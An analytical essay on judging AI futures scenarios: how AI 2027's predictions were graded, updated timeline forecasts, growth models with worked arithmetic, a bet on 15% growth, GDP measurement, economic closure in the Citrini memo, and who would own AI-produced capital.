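In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each number in the story with what had happened. They gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means reality moved as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method, and they reported a headline figure of roughly 65% in February 2026. Individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. By July, new data had raised their preliminary figure to about 75%.

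Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the predicted score for mid-2025 was 85%, up from 72%, but the best model reached 74.5%. For time horizons, the grade depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that matches the story, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the erroneous graph, which was the only version most people had seen.

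Second Thoughts, an online publication, objected that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's speed-up of AI research had reached only 17% of the story's prediction. The objection is serious because the story depends on that speed-up to reach superintelligence in 2027, and an average can hide the shortfall. One of the AI 2027 team replied that revenue, a better measure of real usefulness, had since exceeded the prediction.

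*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Its authors had removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench had been a clear miss. The rise since February is therefore partly due to a change in which predictions they counted.

### The forecasts of 2026

The same update replaced the time horizon with "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, as the main basis for forecasting. The time horizon's weaknesses had become hard to ignore, and Lifland and colleagues even doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an AI that can take over all coding. The simple version of the new forecast assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required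 uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

The requirement is easier to estimate than a time horizon, but the date now depends heavily on the starting value. Anthropic's employees had reported an uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself thought too low, and those values give dates between spring 2029 and spring 2030. Kokotajlo found it striking that uplift, revenue and time horizons led to nearly the same date. He hadn't calculated the results in advance, but he had chosen the settings for all three himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be. His overall median for the automation of coding was November 2027. Brendan Halstead's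 was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

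All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher, which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Lifland and colleagues reached these dates in two ways. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. They also took the August model, kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027. The second method is questionable because the futures they kept were extreme outcomes in a model whose forecast had just proved badly wrong, and they could not reach firm conclusions about why.

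Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings but later changed his mind about what they imply (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). His main objection is that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and doesn't show that an AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else. Progress in other fields may depend on data that people have to collect there, and METR's report gives anyone who already believed this no reason to change their mind. In the AI Futures Project's model, by contrast, the step from superhuman researcher to general expert is another stage of AI research.

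Tadepalli also thinks the speed-up due to AI is smaller than 1.7. Companies whose researchers become more productive have good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and doubling that computing power relative to the trend could by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. In Anthropic's informal staff polls, reported uplift reached 12. Tadepalli calculates that even an uplift of 7 would mean the company would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the typical answer was 40% of staff, which he translates into an uplift of only about 1.3. The two companies may differ, but the gap is large enough to make the polls a poor basis for a date.

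Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also separates the arrival of automated research from what happens afterwards, but he interprets the evidence differently. He argues that METR's report is strong evidence that automation will come sooner and moderate evidence that AI progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next one when computing power stays fixed. Tadepalli's objection still holds if skill outside AI research needs something that better AI researchers can't supply.

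A forecasting model, like an economic growth model, can show that a date follows from stated assumptions. Because this forecasting model was public, outsiders could discover that the graph was wrong and that 15 nanoseconds led to nearly the same answer as 15 minutes. The model cannot show that doublings will keep getting shorter, or that superhuman research leads quickly to superhuman ability in general, because those claims are about systems that did not exist when the forecasters chose their settings. The forecasts in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A scenario has to defend that assumption too, since its governments and companies could decide to slow down.

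## Does the depicted growth follow from the depicted technology?

Many scenarios make claims about how fast the economy will grow after powerful AI arrives. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several such claims from people close to the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10% to 15% a year, compared with the American economy's normal rate of about 2%. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, though three doublings in a decade would need only 23% a year.

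A growth model can show whether the depicted growth would follow if AI arrived on the scenario's date, but it can't confirm that AI will arrive then.

### From a story to a few numbers

The usual tool is a task-based model, which treats the economy as a very large number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or laying a pipe. Either people or machines perform each one. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a model of this kind for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic. To run it, someone has to turn the story into numbers:

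- the share of people's work that AI can affect (m)
- the fraction of cases in which people actually use AI for that work (d)
- the productivity gain in each of those cases (a, in natural logarithms)
- how easily the economy can replace one task with more of another (the elasticity of substitution, σ)

Suppose AI can affect 30% of people's work, people use it in 40% of those cases, and it cuts the cost of each by 36%, which is 0.45 in logarithms. AI then performs 12% of the work. Labour accounts for about 60% of costs, so productivity across the economy rises by roughly

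0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032,

or about 3%.

Stories often give only the first of these numbers. In the Citrini memo, the best AI agents of 2028 are much smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. Such agents could affect at least management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62% of American workers. But if people used AI for only a fifth of that work, it would perform only about 12% of all work, as in the example above. Readers therefore can't infer much about growth from the AI's intelligence unless the author also states how widely people use it.

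### The weak link

The elasticity of substitution matters most when the gains are large. At 0.5, a 1% fall in the price of one task relative to another raises its relative use by only half a percent. A hospital with free diagnoses still needs about as many nurses. Economists call tasks like these complements. If ωᵢ is the share of costs that goes to task i, and xᵢ is the amount of that task performed compared with the start, output compared with the start is

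Y = [Σᵢ ωᵢ xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

With σ = 0.5 this becomes much simpler:

Y = 1 / Σᵢ (ωᵢ / xᵢ).

Suppose AI makes the tasks behind 20% of costs more productive while all workers and machines stay where they are. The other 80% of the sum can't shrink, so output can't exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25 times its old level, however good the AI becomes. The table compares this with an elasticity of 1.

| Productivity gain on tasks worth 20% of costs | Rise in output if σ = 0.5 | Rise in output if σ = 1 |
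|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 11% | 15% |
| 10 times | 22% | 58% |
| 100 times | 24.7% | 151% |
| Unlimited | 25% | Unlimited |

The limit is higher if the freed workers and machines move to the remaining tasks. Each of those tasks then gets a quarter more resources, and output can rise by up to 56%.

Past technologies fit the low elasticity fairly well. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) relates an example from Charles Jones, a co-author of the Anthropic paper. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth stayed near 2%. *On not feeling the AGI* gives an older example from farming, quoting the economist Ben Jones on an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Because food became so cheap, agriculture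 shrank from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, concludes more generally that growth is limited by what is essential yet hard to improve.

The same formula gives a rough figure for AGI without capable robots. Office and professional work makes up about 37% of all costs (62% of labour's 60%). If it became free and nobody changed jobs, output would rise by 60%. If everyone who had done that work moved into physical jobs, output would roughly double, even with no new inventions or extra machines. A doubling adds about 15% a year to growth if it is spread over five years, and about 5% if it is spread over fifteen. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about which of these periods is closer to the truth.

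Korinek and colleagues took the elasticity of 0.5 from earlier work that rests on an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. This is thin evidence for such an important number, since the ceiling disappears at an elasticity of 1.

### When machines can make machines

A weak link has to be a task that machines can't do well, so if machines can do every task, including making more machines, there may be no weak links left.

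In an ordinary growth model, doubling the number of machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only about a third, because each worker has more machines than before and gains less from the extra ones. If machines also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles the output. Growth then depends on how quickly the economy can turn output into more machines:

growth = (share of output invested) × (output per unit of capital) − depreciation.

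In Korinek and colleagues' model, the economy has $3.50 of capital for every dollar of yearly output, and 5% of that capital wears out each year. If people invest a quarter of output, growth is 0.25/3.5 − 0.05, or about 2%, so full automation does not by itself make growth explosive. Growth would be about 9% if people invested half of output, or 20% if they still invested a quarter but machines became productive enough for each dollar of capital to produce a dollar of output a year.

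Saving can therefore affect growth as much as technology does. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports that in a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania, whether growth is 11.7% or 2.2% depends on how saving responds to automation. An author who depicts explosive growth should be able to explain who is investing so much and why they don't spend the money instead.

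Phil Trammell and Anton Korinek cover many versions of this argument in a survey of growth theory that the Anthropic paper draws on. When machines substitute closely enough for people, growth can accelerate greatly while labour's share of income dwindles. Growth can accelerate further if machines also do research, because a new idea can improve every factory without anyone having to discover it again. Doubling both the machines and the ideas then more than doubles output. For much of history, extra output supported a larger population, which could produce more ideas. In modern times, population stopped growing in step with output, but the number of AI workers could grow that way again.

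Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider this return to increasing returns one of three main causes of possible explosive growth, along with the rapid expansion of an AI workforce and the jump in output from extensive automation in a short time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* explains that "explosive" means the world economy grows by 30% a year, which would double it every two to three years. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. Even so, they called explosive growth only plausible and did not think high confidence was warranted.

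### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues do not assume full automation. In their model, AI affects only cognitive work and robots do not improve quickly. Their analysis stops in 2030, and they attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. The table shows results for the start of 2030, relative to the same economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
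| Share of people's work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of work AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of this that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Productivity gain per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
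| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The growth comes from added investment as well as better technology. In the extreme scenario, productivity is 13% higher than without AI. The capital stock is 56% higher, because AI raises the return on capital and people respond by investing more. Unemployment offsets some of the gain.

The depicted growth also comes from how quickly AI's share of people's work rises. The paper puts that share at 1.4% in mid-2026 (14% of the work, in a tenth of the cases). To reach 30% by 2030 along the paper's curves, it has to go from about 17% to 30% in the last year. A scenario that reached the same point ten years later would have much lower growth with the same technology.

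AI's effect on research is surprisingly small. By 2030 the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. This is partly due to the model's design, which gives research a fixed share of GDP, so a 32% larger economy has a 32% larger research budget. New ideas build up slowly, and they do not improve the AI itself. The researchers include any self-improvement in the productivity gain they assume for each task. They say the effect is probably a lower bound, and according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one outside reviewer thought they might be underestimating it. The model therefore can't test the central mechanism of AI 2027, in which AI speeds up AI research. It can only show what the economy would do if that mechanism had already produced very capable AI.

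Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment, while others felt the modest one already understates what is visible in the data.

### How much capital would appear?

If AI makes machines more useful, their owners can charge more to rent them out, which attracts investment. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price. This response is half the long-run estimate they started from, but it exceeds what five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They chose a fairly high value because companies can finance computing hardware on a world market and build it in a year or two. Engineers as well as economists would need to judge whether companies could build it that fast.

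The choice has a large effect on who gains. With an unlimited supply of capital, competition keeps its price down and all the productivity gains go to wages. When capital is scarce, more of the gain goes to its owners, and Korinek and colleagues find that wages can even fall. Applying their published formula to the extreme scenario with other values, and leaving out unemployment and the small research effect, gives these results:

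| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its price | GDP compared with no AI | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +29% | −14% | 40% |
| 3% (the paper's value) | +43% | +6.5% | 45% |
| Unlimited | +58% | +29% | 49% |

(The middle row is higher than the paper's 32% figure for GDP because here every displaced worker finds a job.) All three rows assume the same technology, yet wages can collapse or rise by more than a quarter, so an author needs to say something about investment to justify either scenario. The difference in income also affects whether anyone can buy the output.

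### Where the forecasters disagree

Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively, but they consider annual economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They acknowledge that a standard textbook model with innocuous-looking settings can produce a growth explosion, and that nothing in growth theory limits growth to single digits.

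One recommendation is to start from how rich people will be and then work out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, which would already be a huge change. Growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. This helps readers check a scenario because they can ask what people would buy with ten times the income. It's less useful for a scenario with a short burst of growth, since an economy that grew by 15% in one year and by 4% in each of the other fourteen would also roughly double.

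Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they think must all hold for double-digit growth. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what machines make, rather than shifting to things that still need human labour or scarce materials. Someone must buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much value. Automated research must make technology improve explosively.

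The last of these seems too strict, at least for a few years of growth. In the Anthropic paper's extreme scenario, growth passes 15% even though research contributes almost nothing. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* weakens another. It accepts that the tasks that improve most slowly set the growth rate in the long run, but modifies a growth model by Davidson to show that partial automation could bring decades of double-digit growth before those tasks slow it down. Moll and Imas make a stronger case on speed and spending, since a slow rollout or a shift to human services would lower growth in any of these models.

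GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, gives much higher numbers. In the model, investment in computing power leads to the automation of tasks, which increases the output available for further investment. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth can exceed 20% once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating about 50% to 70%. The researchers had expected the model to produce explosive growth, but not so far short of full automation. With default settings, GATE gives 23% growth for 2027, which the researchers call extremely unlikely. They also describe additions to the model that slow growth.

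Most of the difference in growth between GATE and Moll and Imas seems to come from how soon AI reaches about 30% of the work. At that share, growth is a little over 15% in the Anthropic paper and above 20% in GATE, though the comparison is loose because the models define tasks differently. In the Anthropic paper's substantial scenario, AI does 12% of the work by 2030 and growth is 5.4%, not far above Moll and Imas's baseline.

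Past data can't settle how fast the share will rise. Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied automation in important sectors of the American economy and found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. They argue that automation helps mainly because it moves more tasks to machines, which improve faster. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to growth models fitted to the last 40 years or so, because the relationships they take as fixed may change with AI. He also wants such models to treat AI research separately from other research, so that they can represent AI that improves itself. His criticism is fair, but it is a better reason for wider uncertainty than for any particular higher estimate.

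*The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, centers on the same problem. One side argued that a model becomes less reliable the further it is applied from the conditions it was designed to explain. Tamay Besiroglu replied that growth has accelerated before, with farming and again with the Industrial Revolution, and that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. But those countries could copy existing technology, which the richest economies can't do.

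Another way to estimate growth is to look at what companies are spending on AI, without forecasting what AI can do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, infer growth of about 7% this way, well above the median of 2.5% that economists and other groups gave in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Investors can be wrong, though, and they have overbuilt before.

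### A bet on 15%

Moll has also bet money on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho lose if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, counting only levels recorded at least a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the peak, a recovery from a deep recession wouldn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen took the other side, staking $60,000 against $240,000. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) also reported odds of four to one, but with different stakes and participants, including Dwarkesh Patel betting on fast growth and Robin Hanson against it.

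At these odds, betting on fast growth makes sense for anyone who puts its chance above 20%. Someone who thinks it 25% likely should accept, even though they expect to lose. The bet therefore shows only that MacAskill and the others think explosive growth is more likely than Moll does, not that they think it probable.

The Anthropic paper's extreme scenario would just about win them the bet. Its 15.4% growth is measured in logarithms. That equals 16.6% in ordinary terms, which should still be above 15% after subtracting population growth.

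### What GDP would miss

These models and the bet all measure the transformation by GDP, which could be a poor guide to it. Suppose a woman stops paying a lawyer $500 for a contract and gets equally good help from a free AI. She is better off, but GDP falls by $500 unless she spends the money on something else. Korinek and colleagues leave out the value of AI that people use at home, because most of it lies outside GDP.

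Falling prices also make growth hard to measure. If a company pays a million dollars for AI this year and the same next year for ten times as much work, statisticians have to decide how far the price has fallen. Measured real output of AI will grow tenfold if they record a 90% drop, but not at all if they record no drop. Even with a correct price index, AI will count for less in measured growth as spending moves elsewhere, as happened with food.

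Official figures can also miss income that passes through complicated supply chains. Nvidia, for example, designs chips but has other companies make them. In Epoch AI's report *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), Juniewicz, Carey and colleagues estimate that the statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States. They calculate that this has lowered measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028, which is nearly half of Moll and Imas's baseline.

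GDP can also make a transformation look better than it is. Building a data centre adds to GDP before the AI inside has done any useful work, and even if it never does. If GDP soars in a scenario because machines are building more machines, most people may have seen little benefit so far.

A scenario can be consistent with 5% growth and a completely changed daily life, or with 20% growth and ordinary shops. Readers can test either more easily if the author also gives quantities that don't depend on prices, such as the number of homes built, operations performed or hours people work.

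## Who buys what the machines produce, and with what income?

However fast a depicted economy grows, someone has to buy what it produces. Economic closure is the requirement that everything produced has a buyer and every buyer has a source of income. It follows from how statisticians define output:

output = consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports

Investment here means buying new things that help produce more later, such as factories, data centres and robots. Buying existing shares doesn't count, because it only passes money to whoever held them before. Goods that a company makes but can't sell count as investment in its own inventory, so total spending always equals total output. All spending on output also becomes someone's income, as wages, profit, rent or tax.

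To check a scenario, a reader can ask who owns the machines, what the owners do with their income, who else receives money, and who pays them. If the scenario covers only one country, foreigners can buy some of the output. A scenario for the whole world can't rely on exports in this way, because every export is another country's import.

### When labour's share falls from 60 to 15

In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, workers receive 60 and spend 95% of it, while owners receive 40 and spend 40% of it. The spending rates are illustrative, but richer people do tend to save more of their income. Consumption is 57 + 16 = 73, and investment, government spending and net exports make up the other 27. If machines take over most of the work and labour's share falls to 15, with output and spending rates unchanged, workers spend about 14 and owners 34, so consumption falls to 48.

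| | Before | After, if output stays at 100 | After, if other spending stays at 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | 60 | 15 | 8 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 85 | 44 |
| Consumption | 73 | 48 | 25 |
| Investment, government and net exports | 27 | 52 | 27 |
| Output | 100 | 100 | 52 |

The economy can keep producing 100 only if investment, government purchases and net exports nearly double, from 27 to 52. If they don't rise, a quarter of output goes unsold, so companies cut production. That lowers incomes, people spend less again, and output keeps falling until it reaches 27/(1 − 0.4825), or about 52. This calculation leaves out the central bank's interest rate cuts and the growth in the government's deficit, which would normally soften the fall, and the possibility of a banking crisis, which could make it worse.

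Owners gain little from the slump. Their share of income more than doubles, but their income rises only from 40 to 44. As a group, they would be better off if their customers still had money. But a single company that kept its staff on would pay all of their wages, and the staff would spend most of that money at other companies.

Labour's share of GDP can fall without reducing workers' total income if GDP grows fast enough. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, supposes that AI raises growth per person from 2% to 5% a year. After ten years GDP is about 34% larger than it would have been, so labour's share could fall from 60% to about 45% and workers would still earn as much in total as they would have at 2% growth. At 10% growth the share could fall to about 28%. This calculation is a useful check on scenarios that combine very fast growth with mass poverty, although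 a stable total does little for workers who lose their jobs. It also leaves open who buys the extra output. With the spending rates above and a labour share of 45%, consumption would be 65% of GDP instead of 73%, and other spending would have to make up the difference.

### The Citrini memo step by step

Citrini Research's memo describes an economy in which other spending fails to make up the difference. The trouble starts with software in late 2025, when coding agents become good enough for companies to build programs they used to rent. One corporate buyer threatens to do this and gets a 30% discount. Software companies also lose revenue when their customers lay people off, since a customer with 15% fewer employees cancels 15% of its licences. The software companies then lay off their own staff and buy AI.

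The memo includes the budget of one such company. It used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Employees lose $30 million a year, and AI suppliers gain $15 million. If its sales don't fall, the company can give the other $15 million to shareholders, or to customers through lower prices. All $30 million then still goes to someone, but the new recipients may spend less of it than the employees did.

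In the memo, white-collar workers hold half of all jobs and account for about three quarters of discretionary consumer spending. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and people like her push down the pay of existing drivers. Many of the unemployed live on savings for two or three quarters, so the damage shows up late in the official figures. By the second quarter of 2027, real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row.

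The slump then becomes a credit crisis. Investment funds have lent heavily to software companies whose subscription income looked safe, and Zendesk, which sells customer service software, defaults on a $5 billion loan. Some of the money for these loans comes from life insurance customers. Regulators require insurers to hold more capital against the loans, but the insurers can't raise it on good terms, and markets crash in November 2027. By June 2028 investors are worried about $13 trillion of mortgages, because borrowers with excellent credit records can no longer count on their salaries. Federal tax receipts are 12% below projections, and politicians are arguing over whether to tax AI computing to support displaced workers.

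Real markets reacted within days of the memo's publication. *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a financial technology newsletter by Linas, credits the memo with moving the Dow Jones share index by 821 points. The delivery company DoorDash fell 6.6%, the investment firm KKR 9% and IBM nearly 13%. The memo names DoorDash and KKR among the losers, which makes a connection more likely, but the timing alone can't show how much of these falls the memo caused. Investors could also have good reason to sell DoorDash without believing in the wider crisis. In the memo, AI agents compare dozens of delivery apps and choose the cheapest, which would hurt DoorDash even in a booming economy.

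### Ghost GDP and a real slump

Taken literally, "ghost GDP" can't exist. Citrini Research's memo imagines a cluster of chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. If customers pay for that work, directly or in the price of other goods, the money becomes income for the cluster's owners and suppliers. If nobody pays, the work hardly shows up in GDP, because a data centre can't hold unsold answers as inventory. The memo jokes that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods, which is true, but the people who own the machines do buy such goods.

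The trading firm Citadel Securities raised this objection within days. Its *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) argues that if measured output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. Owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but they still spend some of it, and they can reinvest their profits.

In *On that AI “doom loop”*, Neil Shearing (2026), chief economist of the consultancy Capital Economics, objects that the memo includes the revenue a middleman loses when it is removed but leaves out the money its customers save. In the memo, for example, the commission for a home buyer's agent falls from at least 2.5% to less than 1%. On a $400,000 house, the agent loses at least $6,000, which someone else in the sale keeps.

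These replies refute the idea of output that nobody buys or owns, but they don't rule out a slump. The accounting rule holds in every column of the table above, including the one in which output falls by almost half. Citadel Securities is right that output can't boom while total spending collapses. But the memo also describes real GDP falling, which is consistent with the rule, though it confuses the point by later saying of 2028 that "the output is still there". The most charitable reading is that each remaining worker produces more while total production is down.

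Shearing accepts that a slump could follow if a few technology companies collect the gains as profit and save them, with demand and incomes falling and unemployment rising. He expects governments to respond by taxing the excess profits and spending the money, and points to how readily they acted during the pandemic. Citadel Securities thinks a lasting slump would require much faster adoption, almost complete replacement of workers, no response from government, hardly any new investment and unlimited growth in computing. But a slump of two or three years would require only a delay before other spending catches up.

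In the memo, labour's share of GDP falls from 56% to 46%. At the spending rates in the worked example, that removes consumption worth 5.5% of GDP. The largest cloud companies are still spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, or $600 billion to $800 billion a year. Citadel Securities put actual AI investment in early 2026 at $650 billion, about 2% of GDP. Data centre spending in the memo has therefore grown by at most half a percent of GDP, which offsets less than a tenth of the lost consumption.

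The recession therefore fits the memo's investment figures, but those figures are hard to believe. Citadel Securities estimates that replacing white-collar work would take orders of magnitude more computing, yet in the memo AI replaces much of that work while construction spending barely rises. Falling AI prices could explain part of this discrepancy. If companies had to build much more, the construction would support demand.

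At least two things would slow the spiral, although Citrini Research also writes that it has "no natural brake". As Citadel Securities points out, rising demand for computing raises its price, and companies stop replacing workers once computing costs more than labour. Falling wages make this happen sooner. A government that spends as much as before while collecting less tax also cushions the slump by adding to demand. In the worked example, if other spending stayed at 27, output would stop falling at 45 even if labour's share fell to zero, though that would still be a catastrophe.

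### Can owners keep an economy going?

A short slump is weak evidence about whether an economy could run permanently with hardly any paid labour, because spending has more time to adjust over decades. In a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference volume, Restrepo (2025) models the long run, assuming that computing can do all economically valuable work. In his model, people may keep some jobs that growth doesn't depend on, but wages approach the cost of the computing that could do the same work, and labour's share of GDP approaches zero.

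In the Citrini memo, an AI agent does the work of the $180,000 product manager for $200 a month. Under this rule, her pay for the same work would approach $2,400 a year. It would be higher if computing became scarce, because her pay depends on the value of the computing in its best other use. Wages can also be high with a labour share near zero if output grows enough.

In the worked example, an economy without wages would have consumption of 40, all of it by owners. If the government buys 20, investment has to make up the remaining 40. Owners could spend that on robots and power plants used to build more robots and power plants. The accounts balance even if most people aren't customers, but they don't explain why owners would keep investing so much instead of consuming more.

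In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that when nearly all income comes from investments, the people who save most eventually own nearly everything. Owners who prefer to spend gradually drop out of the top group, leaving those who like to accumulate wealth.

Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate unless wars, taxes or wasteful heirs intervene. They think he was wrong about the past, because as long as machines needed workers, accumulating more capital lowered its returns and raised wages. Once machines can do without workers, they argue, this no longer happens, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%.

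Trammell and Patel acknowledge that labour's share of income could rise if some important goods still needed human labour. For that to happen, customers would have to keep paying for human work even when the machine-made alternative was plentiful. A few jobs that only people can do wouldn't be enough.

### Who owns and inherits the machines

Today's shareholdings suggest who would receive the income. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the poorer half own 1%. Many poorer families own a house, but a cheap house doesn't help produce chips or robots.

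If all income came from capital and people owned capital in the same proportions as today, the poorest half of the population would live on 1% of national income. If the economy then grew tenfold, that half would receive the equivalent of 10% of today's output, or a fifth of today's average income per person. A scenario in which everyone is rich because everyone owns shares therefore needs far more than tenfold growth, or a more equal distribution of shares.

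Inheritance would matter more as well. Young people can now acquire capital gradually by saving part of their wages. Without wages they would have only what their parents or the state gave them, and a family that spent its fortune could almost never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more trusts that prevent heirs from spending the capital. They also note that small investors have little access to private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

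One proposed remedy is a high, progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide because robot factories need no local workforce, so investors could build the next one wherever taxes were lower. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade if the return were 5% a year, and in less than a year if it were 100%.

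In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) examines the claims that labour's share goes to zero and that a global capital tax is essentially the only way to contain inequality. He says the debate confuses how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. These questions need separate answers in a scenario too, because a labour share of zero does not by itself determine who owns the capital.

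Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks the premises don't fit together. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to assume that AI does everything while property law stays the same. The two can logically coexist, and AI might even help to enforce property rights. But the objection identifies a missing step, because an author who gives all production to machines has to explain why a share certificate from 2026 still entitles anyone to their output. (Whether rulers would go on honouring such claims is a separate problem.)

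A reader of the essay went further and argued that AIs will probably end up owning the capital. A rapid transition would create new kinds of capital that ordinary investors can't easily buy or value, and AIs would understand these better than people do. AI owners could buy chips and electricity from one another, and the accounts would balance with no human customers. So economic closure can show that an economy is possible, but not that people have any place in it.

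### The citizen's dividend in AI 2040

If most people own few machines and earn little, someone has to pay them so they can buy what the machines produce. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) calculates that, under present economic conditions, AI profits could fund a basic income worth 11% of GDP without new taxes or new jobs once AI is about five to six times as productive as existing automation. That income is small compared with the wages lost in the worked example, where moving 11 from owners to workers raises consumption by about 6 and leaves most of the gap of 25.

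Governments also rely on wages for revenue. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examine how AI could affect American federal debt in long-term scenarios with different combinations of faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a higher capital share of income. If many people lose their jobs while more income goes to capital, the government has more people to support and less wage income to tax, so a scenario's author has to say what replaces the lost revenue.

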